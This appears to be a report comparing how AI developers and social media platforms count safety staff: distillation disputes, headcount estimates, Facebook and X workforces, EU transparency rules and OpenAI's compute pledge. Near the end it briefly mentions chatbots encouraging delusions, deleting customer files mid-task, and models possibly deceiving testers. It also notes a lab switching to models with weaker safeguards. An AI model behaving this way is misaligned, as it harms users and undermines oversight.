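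*The distillation panic*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, objects mainly to the word "distillation". It argues that the real problem is the abuse of access, since much of the industry trains on answers from competitors' models and the companies have rarely enforced their terms against the practice. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly".

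An American start-up's copy could lose the same safeguards as a Chinese one, but the labs that Anthropic accused in February and September were all Chinese. Anthropic's concern about authoritarian governments partly explains this. The size of the campaigns may explain more, because Anthropic attributes the 151 million exchanges it found between May and July to Alibaba alone.

Other critics have attacked Anthropic's motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes commentators who pointed out that the company had itself been accused of overreaching in its data collection, including in a case over scraping Reddit. He also notes its $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit by authors over the books it used for training. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the Chinese expert Tian Feng called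 the accusations a way to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic itself accused a few months later. Even if these charges are fair, a company with selfish motives can still be right that a copied model is dangerous.

The best evidence for the safety argument is one campaign in the September report. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu was trying to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models. It gave up on Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because the safeguards got in the way, and switched to models its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Staff who blocked that campaign could reasonably claim to have slowed the spread of a dangerous ability. Overall, though, the campaigns mostly targeted coding, data analysis and reasoning, which are also what Anthropic's customers pay for.

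Anthropic would almost certainly want a Frontier Abuse lead even if copied models were harmless, because any company would want to stop a competitor from getting its main product cheaply through fake accounts. The job is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit. It may still reduce a severe risk, and someone measuring protection regardless of motive could reasonably count part of the lead's time.

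### Classifying hours of work

A team's name is not enough to classify its hours, because staff with a commercial or administrative task sometimes stop more dangerous activity than their job title suggests. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The company's biological classifier let most of the work through because it targets known weapons of catastrophic potential, not new compounds like these. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional restrictions, so a timesheet would probably list the bans as access control.

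Proxy services make the hours even harder to divide. They open accounts in bulk and resell access to people Anthropic does not accept as customers. The labs that copied Claude and the operator of a network of deceptive dating apps both used them. One resold account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

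Suppose an analyst spends ten hours investigating a proxy service with 1,000 accounts. Of these, 700 belong to ordinary programmers in unsupported countries, 299 to a lab that is copying the model, and one to a person seeking help with a dangerous virus. If the company divides the analyst's time equally among the accounts, it counts 36 seconds as work on severe misuse. But if the virus account prompted the investigation, it would be just as sensible to count all ten hours.

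Department names can be misleading about the work staff do. Anthropic has advertised for privacy researchers under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", and their work includes designing new technical methods and auditing how models use data. Counting that whole department as enforcement staff would misclassify them. At OpenAI, counting only the posts listed under Trust & Safety would miss the analyst in User Operations who takes urgent safety cases overnight.

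## How many people do AI developers employ on safety, and who is in the count?

Published estimates of how many people work on safety at a large AI developer run from two or three, at Elon Musk's xAI, to about 200, at OpenAI. Some of that spread reflects real differences between companies, but two estimates for OpenAI alone, made roughly eight months apart, are 15 and about 200. The figures come from web pages, research papers, anonymous sources and, in one case, court testimony. None comes from a staff list published by a company.

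### An estimate from public profiles

Glass.ai made the only estimate that covers several companies with a broad definition, for Olson's March 2026 column. According to Mint, it identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, and the other three companies together employed 254.

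Glass.ai searched public web pages. The column doesn't give the search terms or divide the 373 by type of work, so it is unclear how many are trust-and-safety staff. The search would probably find an analyst whose LinkedIn profile includes the words "Trust & Safety", but it might miss one whose title is Safeguards Enforcement Analyst. Staff who investigate criminal gangs also have good reason not to name their employer online.

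Olson accepts that the search probably missed some staff. But it also counted bug bounty participants and temporary fellows, who are hard to describe as full-time employees, and the column doesn't give their number. If they made up 30 of Anthropic's 119, for example, the company would have had 89 regular safety employees, a quarter fewer than the published figure.

Three companies called the estimate too low. OpenAI said only that it had large and growing teams working on safety, and a Google DeepMind spokeswoman described an extensive team contributing from across the company. Anthropic went furthest, saying that the figure of 119 "materially understates" its safety staff. It gave no number of its own, although it must have had at least a rough one to know that 119 was materially wrong. xAI didn't answer Olson's emails.

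The objection may well be correct, but it weakens Olson's argument less than it seems to. She was writing about an imbalance, and a search that misses a third of employees in every role still gets the share right, even though both totals are too low. To show that 3.4 percent is too low, the companies would need to show that the search missed safety staff more often than other employees. Anthropic's point that safety work goes on in all its key teams implies this, because an engineer who works on safety within a product team may have a job title that doesn't mention it. Even so, if Glass.ai had missed half of the safety staff and nobody else, the true share would be a little under 7 percent, which is still low enough to support Olson's argument.

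The average also hides differences between the companies. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), and Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. If the total for all four companies was only slightly above 11,000, Anthropic and xAI together had between 2,500 and 3,000 people. Anthropic's 119 would then be at least 4 percent of its staff, while the average for the other three would be below 3 percent. This suggests that the estimate Anthropic complained about showed it in a better light than its competitors, but the calculation mixes figures from different sources and would fail if the real total was much larger.

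### An estimate from inside OpenAI

The figure of about 200 for OpenAI comes from Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, describe him as a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. He also sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but not on the for-profit company's board. He is therefore far more likely to know the number than someone searching LinkedIn, but he oversees the work and doesn't run the teams day to day. "About 200" is presumably a round number that he remembered or had looked up before testifying.

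The number was also useful to OpenAI's side, because Musk's lawyers were arguing that money had overridden ethics at the company, and a large safety staff is evidence against that. This is no reason to think Kolter exaggerated, since a witness has strong reasons not to. But "work on safety" is a loose term, and someone can answer honestly while choosing its broader meaning.

The groups he listed show that he used a fairly broad meaning of "safety". The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) names the alignment team, the model policy team (which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification of model behaviour) and "other teams" for investigations. It also names the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), and the preparedness team, which deals with OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe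 harm.

At least one senior figure at a major developer, testifying about its safety staff, counted some trust-and-safety staff together with alignment researchers. Of the teams in that total, only the alignment team clearly does alignment research, although some of the evaluations may also test whether a model pursues its intended aims. Work on guardrails is mostly misuse prevention. The investigators do what Anthropic calls threat intelligence, which is part of trust and safety.

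It is less clear whether he included all of them. OpenAI's Trust, Safety & Risk Operations teams don't appear by name in The Verge's list. They might be among the "other teams", or OpenAI might classify them as customer support. Contracted reviewers aren't listed either. The figure of 200 could therefore cover many kinds of work and still leave out most of the people who read reports of abuse.

Team names also change. At the trial, Kolter had to explain what had become of the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which OpenAI had dissolved amid controversy. He said other teams were doing some of that research. A count of only the superalignment team's staff would have fallen to zero, even though some of the research continued. It would be just as wrong to assume that nothing was lost, because "some" could mean nearly all of the research or very little.

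OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again in July 2026, two months after the testimony. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relies on a Wired report, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development". Integration may improve the work, since people who help design a model can prevent problems that others would only discover later, but it also makes safety staff harder to count. If a researcher both improves a model and tests its safeguards, a manager could reasonably count them as safety staff or not, so the total could rise or fall without anybody changing what they do.

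### Counts of specialists

Estimates are much smaller when they cover only one kind of specialist. A September 2025 survey of the AI safety field lists 15 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. These figures cover teams that work full time on technical AI safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A separate list for non-technical work, such as research on government policy, adds 10 people at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind. Neither list has a category for trust and safety.

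The person who compiled the survey used an AI research tool to find organisations and then estimated their staff from their websites. For the large developers, he estimated how many people had likely produced their research agendas and publications. The figure of 15 is therefore inferred from published work. It would not include a researcher who spent the year on tests that OpenAI did not publish, or one who had joined the month before.

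One reader of the survey was surprised at how few technical safety researchers it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The compiler agreed that he might have underestimated both companies because they had grown so fast. He also said a weakness of his approach was that a company may have many employees who work on safety some of the time, and together they could add a lot to the full-time equivalent total. Another reader, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, estimated that it had 18 technical safety researchers, not the 10 in the survey.

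The survey also overcounted some organisations. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, pointed out that the 25 people listed there covered a wide range of ethics and humanities research, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of it bore on the risks in question. People who know these organisations well disagree with the survey by wide margins, so its figures for secretive companies deserve no more trust. Those figures suggest only that the number of *visible* safety researchers at each company was in the tens.

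The smallest estimate covers a different group, specialists in severe misuse. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, citing two sources, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's app. Similar teams at OpenAI or other competitors had dozens. The count leaves out ordinary enforcement and alignment research, the latter of which the 2025 survey includes.

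It also leaves out people who worried about the same products from another part of Musk's business. The social media site X had safety teams of its own, and they repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. That is trust-and-safety work on an AI system by any reasonable definition. An outsider who took "two or three" as the number of people trying to prevent harm from Musk's AI would miss all of them. (They might reply that the warnings had little effect, but that is a complaint about influence, and a larger headcount would not necessarily have fixed it.)

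The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Company | People | Source and date | Who is in the count | Trust-and-safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | The Washington Post, for most of 2025 | Team for preventing major harms | Severe misuse only |
| OpenAI | 15 | Field survey, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Left out |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Field survey, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Left out |
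| Anthropic | 40 | Field survey, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Left out |
| Anthropic | 119 | Glass.ai for Olson, March 2026 | People whose public traces suggest safety work, possibly including fellows and bug bounty participants | Unclear |
| OpenAI | About 200 | Kolter in The Verge, May 2026 | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | Investigators included, others unclear |

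Rows from different sources can't sensibly be added or compared. The survey counts 645 people in technical safety research at 70 organisations, including universities and nonprofits around the world. Glass.ai's count of 373 people at four companies would be more than half of that total, but the survey counts only 85 people at three of those companies and doesn't list the fourth, xAI.

### Why the two figures for OpenAI differ

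Tetley reports that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026. The survey's 15 people are 0.3 percent of that total, and Kolter's 200 are 4.4 percent. A critic could cite the lower figure and a spokesperson the higher one, which is 13 times as large, and both would be quoting a real source.

Both percentages are slightly off because neither count dates from March. OpenAI had fewer employees in September 2025, so the 15 researchers were a somewhat larger share of the company than 0.3 percent. It had probably grown by the time Kolter testified. The company planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and steady hiring would have brought it to about 5,200 by mid-May, making 200 people 3.8 percent of the total. If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees and still had 200 safety staff, their share would fall to 2.5 percent. It would need about 356 to keep the share at 4.4 percent. Tetley reports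 that the new employees would mostly work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Of these, only research seems likely to include many safety staff.

These corrections fall far short of explaining the 13-fold difference between the two figures. Growth in safety research doesn't explain it either, unless it was extraordinary. The survey estimates that technical safety staff across the field grew by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 15 researchers would have become 17 by May 2026. Even if OpenAI had doubled their number to 30 in those eight months, 170 people would still be unaccounted for.

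The survey's method probably explains more. For the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the reader's estimate was 1.8 times the published one. If the survey undercounted OpenAI as badly, its count of 15 there should have been 27, or about 31 with eight months of growth at the field's usual rate. The undercount at OpenAI could be far worse, because the company keeps much of its work private, while a university group generally wants people to know who works there. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI had 60 or 80 people doing technical safety research in September 2025.

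The rest of the gap comes from differing definitions of safety staff. Someone who runs a misuse classifier, prepares a model for release or investigates a spy's account would belong in Kolter's total but not in the survey's. On the assumptions above, such people would make up about 170 of the 200, or about 120 if there were 80 technical researchers. Definition therefore seems to be the largest single reason for the gap, though the size of its contribution is a guess. Most of the groups Kolter added to alignment are not trust and safety in the usual sense. Testing a model for dangerous abilities has little in common with reviewing accounts, so even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't tell us how many enforcement staff OpenAI has.

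### Do operational staff outnumber researchers?

At some developers, most safety staff may be operational staff, who review cases, investigate accounts and answer urgent reports, and they may outnumber researchers many times over. The published figures can't establish this, despite the gap between 15 and 200, and for OpenAI's own employees they are slight evidence against it.

If "many times over" means at least five to one, and that ratio held within Kolter's 200, about 167 people would be operational and only 33 would remain for alignment, guardrails, evaluations, preparedness and the Model Spec combined. The Washington Post's sources spoke of dozens of people on the teams that prevent major harms at OpenAI or other competitors. If OpenAI has dozens, that group alone could account for most or all of the 33. A ratio of two to one, or one to one, would fit Kolter's list better.

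But the operational staff may mostly be outside the 200, in user operations or on the payroll of outside firms. At the imaginary developer with 2,000 employees, the ratio of operational staff to researchers depends on who is counted. The company has 80 people in research, counting both alignment and better defences against abuse, and 160 detection engineers, policy writers, analysts and investigators, a ratio of two to one. Including its 300 contracted reviewers raises the ratio of operational staff to researchers to almost six to one. If only the 60 alignment researchers are then counted on the research side, it rises to nearly eight to one.

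Anthropic's figures allow another rough check. At ten minutes each, the appeals it received in the first half of 2026 would occupy about 64 full-time staff, more than half of the 119 people Glass.ai found for *all* of Anthropic's safety work. That share seems implausibly high. Appeals may take less time, perhaps two minutes each, or software may reject most of them. Contractors may do the reading, or Glass.ai may have missed the reviewers because their profiles don't mention safety. If software does most of the work, Anthropic may have few operational staff, but if contractors do it, researchers could easily be a small minority of everyone involved.

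To settle the question, a developer would have to publish the number of full-time equivalents in each kind of work on a single date, with contracted reviewers counted separately. No major AI developer appears to have done this. Even a leaked staff directory would be a poor substitute, because departments mix the kinds of work. For now, the claim is a reasonable guess about a company with a huge free service and many contractors, but it is doubtful if only employees are counted.

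### If safety is everyone's job

Elon Musk's view of safety work would make these counts meaningless. In February 2026, after several cofounders and other employees had left xAI, a former employee told a reporter that "Safety is a dead org" there, and an organisation chart that Musk shared showed no safety team. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes Musk's reply on X that "everyone's job is safety." Musk added that safety was not "some fake department" with no power, there to calm outsiders. As proof, he said that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team and that they make the safest car and the safest rocket.

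Taken literally, this statement counts every employee as safety staff, including salespeople. The safety share would be 100 percent at xAI and at any other company whose chief executive said the same. xAI's share would also have been 100 percent throughout 2025, when, according to the Washington Post, two or three people there were responsible for preventing major harms.

thezvi agrees that everyone at an AI company should care about safety, but argues that this doesn't remove the need for people who work on nothing else. Security, recruitment and testing are everyone's job in the same sense, and companies still have departments for them. The post also disputes Musk's examples. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The SpaceX example is the stronger one. Environmental, health and safety teams usually deal with accidents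 at work and pollution, so Tesla could have one and still have no separate team for the safety of its cars.

xAI's own recruitment doesn't quite fit Musk's description either. An undated advert, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, is for a post in Bastrop, Texas, with a choice of two five-day shift patterns that together cover the whole week. It warns that the work may involve seeing violent threats and pornography. That sounds much like trust and safety at any large internet company. The advert may be older than Musk's remark, so it doesn't prove that he was wrong about the company in February. But at some point xAI wanted a manager whose job was safety in a sense in which an accountant's is not.

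Musk has a point about power, since a large department that nobody listens to may prevent less harm than a few people who can stop a launch. Field and Lopatto report Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Those requests might have protected users more than another fifty analysts would have, but they would not change OpenAI's safety total. Olson cites former employees of AI companies who had rarely seen anyone hold back a model over safety concerns. If they are right, doubling the safety staff might not change much.

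A small headcount can also be a misleading guide to results. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding, as an example of a technology company getting a lot of attention for a humanitarian project with few staff. But the example also shows that a dozen good researchers can sometimes solve a very hard problem, so 15 or 30 alignment researchers are not necessarily too few. It is less useful for enforcement, where the work grows with the number of users and even a dozen excellent analysts would not have enough time to do it all.

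Counting is still useful, and Anthropic's reply to Olson suggests that the company agrees. Anthropic complained that the 119 left out people whose "day job" is reducing risks. To make that complaint, it must be able to tell those people apart from the rest of its staff, so it could also count them.

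## What did large safety workforces at social media companies consist of?

At Facebook, the best-known example, more than a third of the safety workforce appear to have been contracted reviewers. It is much less clear what the rest do. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has said since that year that about 40,000 people work on "safety and security", 200 times the total Zico Kolter gave for OpenAI. Outsiders know more about the cuts at X, formerly Twitter, because an Australian regulator made the company report them by role. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish the number of people who moderate their content.

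### From 10,000 to 40,000 at Facebook

The figure goes back at least to November 2017, when members of the US Congress were proposing to regulate online political advertising. On a call with investors, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that about 10,000 people already worked on safety and security, and that he planned to double that number within a year "to better enforce our community standards and review ads" (Meta, 2017). According to VentureBeat's *Zuckerberg* (2017), finance chief Dave Wehner added that some of the extra 10,000 might not be Facebook employees.

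Facebook's *Hard Questions* (July 2018) gave a partial breakdown of the company's safety teams, which were growing towards a planned 20,000 people. They included 7,500 content reviewers, who were a mix of employees, contractors and staff of partner firms. Reviewers were therefore well under half the planned total, although Facebook was still adding more.

Facebook's total had passed 35,000 by October 2019 and reached 40,000 by September 2021, according to *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021). Wagner's opening sentence called these workers employees, but a company spokesman told him that the figure included outside contractors who moderated content.

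The number has hardly changed since. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada told Canadian parliamentarians that 40,000 people worked on safety and security worldwide (openparliament.ca, 2024). The official also said Meta had invested more than $50 billion in this work since 2016, compared with the $13 billion Facebook had announced three years earlier. If both sums cover the same things, annual spending more than quadrupled while the headcount stayed the same. Meta may have spent the extra money on software and computing power, or it may have changed what it counted as safety spending. The company may also have kept repeating the 40,000 figure without updating it carefully.

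The best information on contractors comes from Meta (2022), which said its partner companies had more than 15,000 reviewers. They worked at over 20 sites and covered more than 50 languages. They made up at least 37 percent of the total of 40,000 from a few months earlier. Meta also had full-time employees who reviewed content as part of a larger job, but it didn't say how many.

That leaves up to 25,000 people. Zuckerberg's remarks in 2017 suggest what some of them did. He mentioned engineers working on security, people looking for "bad actors", new AI systems for detecting bad actors and bad content, and the review of adverts. Advert review is hard to classify because it can mean rejecting an advert for a fake investment scheme, which protects users from fraud, or checking whether an advert meets a rule about image quality, which mainly protects the product. "Security" is just as broad,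 and might include people who protect the company's own network from hackers.

### What the total did not show

Facebook announced its figure of 40,000 safety and security workers a few days after the Wall Street Journal had published damaging reports about it. AzVision's *Facebook spent over $13 bln on safety, security since 2016* (2021), a repost of a Reuters story, cites the newspaper's findings that Facebook had played down Instagram's negative effects on young users and had responded weakly when employees raised alarms about human traffickers using its platform in developing countries.

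Both criticisms are consistent with the headcount. Facebook could have had 40,000 people on safety and still had too few with the time, language skills or authority to act on what employees had found in a particular country. Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021) put the number at 10,000 five years earlier. The increase shows that the company had put far more people on the work, but not where they were.

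Even a large number of reviewers can leave some languages with very thin coverage. Meta had no reason to spread its 15,000 contracted reviewers evenly across languages, because some languages have hundreds of times more users than others. An even split over 50 languages would give each one 300 reviewers, with about 71 on duty at any moment, since it takes about 4.2 full-time staff to keep one person on duty around the clock. A language with 12 reviewers would have fewer than three on duty at a time to handle everything from murder threats to stolen holiday photographs. Meta's total would stay the same if all 12 were moved to English.

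The total also does not show differences in working conditions. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, Osofsky (2019), then Facebook's vice president of global operations, responded to "questions, misunderstandings and accusations" about how the company treated and paid these workers. He accepted that Facebook was responsible for demanding that its partners support their staff well. This was a reasonable answer, but the arrangement was indirect. Facebook could include a reviewer in its safety workforce while another company paid the reviewer's wages and arranged any counselling.

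None of this makes the 40,000 figure false, and it is decent evidence that Facebook devoted a lot of resources to enforcing its rules. Zuckerberg told investors that the spending would significantly affect Facebook's profits, and a company rarely gives that warning about a token effort. The figure shows little, however, about which users benefited.

### How X's cuts differed by role

The strongest evidence for dividing a safety total by role comes from X. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut its staff. In June 2023, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a legal notice requiring it to explain what it was doing about online hate. X had previously estimated its overall staff cuts, but its reply included the first specific figures on where it had made them. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the main results.

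| Group at X | Change after the takeover |
| --- | --- |
| All trust-and-safety staff worldwide | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | −80% |
| Moderators whom X employed directly | −52% |
| Trust-and-safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region | −45% |
| Public policy staff worldwide | −78% |
| Public policy staff in Australia | −100% |

Four out of five of X's safety engineers had gone, as the second row shows. This makes the cuts look much worse than they do in the first row alone, which might suggest that X kept most of its safety work. Losing an engineer can matter more than losing a reviewer, because one engineer's detection tool may check millions of posts.

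If engineers and employed moderators lost far more than the overall 30 percent, other groups must have lost less. A hypothetical company with 1,000 trust-and-safety staff might have 100 engineers, 100 employed moderators and 800 people doing other work. Cutting the first two groups as X did would leave 20 engineers and 48 moderators. For the total to fall by 30 percent, to 700, the third group would have to shrink from 800 to 632, a cut of 21 percent. The regulator's summary has no separate percentage for contracted moderators, but if X's total included them, they may well have been among the staff it cut least.

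Regional differences could also disappear in a worldwide total. X had no public policy staff left in Australia, and it told eSafety that after losing its local policy and trust-and-safety staff, it had not formally engaged with any First Nations organisations up to May 2023. Losing a handful of people in one country would barely change a worldwide total of several thousand, but an Australian organisation might have lost the only people at the company it knew how to reach.

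X's median time to respond to users' reports also rose, by 20 percent for hateful tweets and by 75 percent for hateful direct messages. The slower response to direct messages is particularly worrying because X relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful conduct there. The delays coincided with the staff cuts, but that doesn't prove the cuts caused them. X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, a figure that apparently covers only Australia, and more abusive accounts could have led to more reports. Still, the delays make it hard to argue that X had merely become more efficient.

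Even a good breakdown of staff has limits. X said it had no full-time staff who worked only on hateful conduct, although broader teams dealt with it. Counting only specialists would give zero and understate the work, while counting everyone on the broader teams would overstate it. The same problem arises with engineers at AI developers who work on safety for part of the week.

X provided the breakdown only because eSafety had legal power to demand it, and even then it was slow to do so. The regulator extended the deadline twice, and some of the answers X gave by the final date were wrong, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. X later corrected some of them, but eSafety still formally notified the company that it had failed to comply. A voluntary request from a journalist, such as Olson's to the AI labs, puts much less pressure on a company to answer.

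### What EU law requires of large platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some online services to publish part of this breakdown at least every six months. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU once the European Commission designates them as "very large". It appears in Article 42, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces.

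Very large online platforms, such as YouTube, have to report how many people moderate content for the service in the EU, divided by official language. The count has to include people who handle reports of illegal content and users' complaints about moderation decisions. The platforms also have to describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support, and publish indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation in each language. Readers can therefore see whether a language with few moderators also has inaccurate automated moderation.

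The first of these disclosures came out in 2023, and DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) treated them as a first look at staffing that platforms had not previously disclosed. But companies reported in different ways, which made comparison difficult, as the European Commission acknowledges in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect*. For example, a single Google report for the first half of 2025 covered Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. Moderating restaurant reviews on Maps is quite different from moderating videos on YouTube, and a reader would learn little about either from a combined number of moderators.

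The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required the companies to collect their data according to a common template since July 2025. They must publish a separate, machine-readable report for each service within two months of the end of each half-year. To be counted for a language, a moderator must understand it at level B2 or higher on the common European scale, roughly the level needed to follow a newspaper article or a complicated argument. Without this minimum, a company could count reviewers who had only a basic knowledge of the language.

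A moderator who understands both Czech and Slovak could presumably appear in both rows of the language figures, so adding up the rows may overcount the staff. The template calls for whole numbers, so a person who spends an hour a week on Slovak might count the same as one who works on it every day. The reporting duty covers only content moderation for the EU, so engineers who protect accounts from hackers, or staff who investigate an influence operation aimed at Brazil, may not appear at all.

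### ChatGPT under the Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as very large. It is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The company has four months to comply with the additional duties, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules*, so they should apply from around the start of 2027.

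ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act probably won't require OpenAI to publish its number of moderators. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. The part of Article 42 that requires staff numbers, languages and qualifications names only platforms. DFRLab described it as applying to search engines as well, but the text of the Act doesn't support that reading. The Commission's instructions for the template also mention only platforms when describing this requirement.

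The choice of category was not obvious. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a legal paper from before the decision, examined whether ChatGPT fitted better as a search engine or a platform. If the Commission had chosen "platform", OpenAI would have had to publish the number, languages and qualifications of the people who moderate content for ChatGPT in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions about the designation over the coming months, which may clarify OpenAI's reporting duties.

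With ChatGPT classified as a search engine, OpenAI still has to publish information about its moderation, its use of automated tools, and its number of users in each EU country. It also has to publish a risk assessment of its service, the measures it has taken against those risks, and the results of an independent audit, though it may remove confidential or security-sensitive details from the public versions. The first moderation report is due within two months of the duties beginning to apply, which would be around the end of February 2027. OpenAI could add staff numbers voluntarily.

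Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* suggests what OpenAI's report might look like, because Bing is also a designated search engine and includes AI features. In the first half of 2026, Bing had about 172 million average monthly users in the EU and received 31 government orders to act against illegal content. Its image and video generators led to 1,817 appeals. At ten minutes each, these would take less than a third of one full-time employee's time. The report describes reviewers' training and counselling and how Microsoft checks their decisions, but it doesn't give the number of reviewers.

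Microsoft also argues that Bing's search and AI features generally don't carry out "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users don't provide the answers that Bing generates and Bing doesn't host them as it would a user's post. If OpenAI takes the same view, changing ChatGPT's category might not reveal much either, because many of the people who keep its answers safe would not legally count as moderators.

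### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Social media companies and AI developers are most comparable in how they enforce rules against users. For example, a fraudster breaks a rule by posting fake bank notices on Facebook or by asking Claude to write them. Both kinds of company follow much the same steps, from setting a rule to handling an appeal, and both use outside reviewers. The question of how many of Facebook's 40,000 safety workers were contractors therefore also applies to any large safety total from an AI developer.

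An AI developer with as many users as Facebook would not necessarily need as many reviewers. On social media, other people can see and report a public post, and the recipient of a hateful direct message can complain. When a fraudster asks a chatbot for fifty fake bank messages, usually nobody else sees the request, and the people who later receive the messages may not know which model wrote them. The developer therefore has to rely more on classifiers and investigators. A smaller enforcement staff may reflect this difference in the work, so it is weak evidence of neglect.

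Comparing AI developers with social media companies is much less useful when the harm comes from the model itself. A social media company's safety work is mainly moderating what its users post, and it can often deal with a harmful post by removing it. An AI developer also has to make its model safe. If a chatbot encourages a lonely user's delusions, or deletes a customer's files while trying to finish a task, the user may have broken no rule, and closing the account would only punish the victim. Another 10,000 moderators might find more examples of the problem, but the developer would still need people who can find out why the model behaved that way and change it.

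Social media companies have a partial equivalent of this problem. The Wall Street Journal's findings about Instagram and young people concerned the effects of the product itself, which moderators can't fix by removing individual posts. X admitted that, as of May 2023, it had run no tests on its recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts people see) to reduce the risk of spreading hateful conduct. The staff who study and redesign such systems are the closest thing a social media company has to alignment researchers, and Meta's figure of 40,000 doesn't show how many there are. But a recommender system mostly chooses among things people have written, while alignment researchers also have to consider whether a model might deceive its testers.

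Facebook's staffing is therefore a poor model for the proportions of an AI developer's safety staff. If the imaginary developer with 60 alignment researchers hired 15,000 contracted reviewers, the researchers' share of its broad safety total would drop from 25 percent to 0.4 percent.

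## What changes when safety is counted in money or computing power?

Measuring safety in money or computing power changes which work looks large, but companies still have to decide which work counts as safety. A company that reports its computing power doesn't have to decide whether an account reviewer is a safety employee, but it does have to decide whether the classifiers that send cases to that reviewer are safety work. Those classifiers can use more computing power than all its alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote computing power to safety, and within about a year it was describing that promise in much broader terms.

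### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem ("compute" means computing power). They expected many teams to contribute, but they described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, disinformation and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under that wording, the computing power used to run a fraud classifier does not count toward the 20 percent.

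The amount pledged was much less clear than its purpose. If a company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, 20 percent would be 20,000 chips. Setting aside all 20,000 for the full four years would give the researchers 80,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for one year). Spreading the 20 percent over the period, at 5 percent a year, would give them 20,000 chip-years. The pledge also covered only what the company had secured by that date, so the share shrinks as the company adds chips. If it has a million chips by 2027, the 20,000 would be 2 percent of them.

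OpenAI's own researchers apparently didn't know which calculation applied to the promised 20%. A source familiar with the team said nobody had set clear metrics (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). On one reading, the team might get 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

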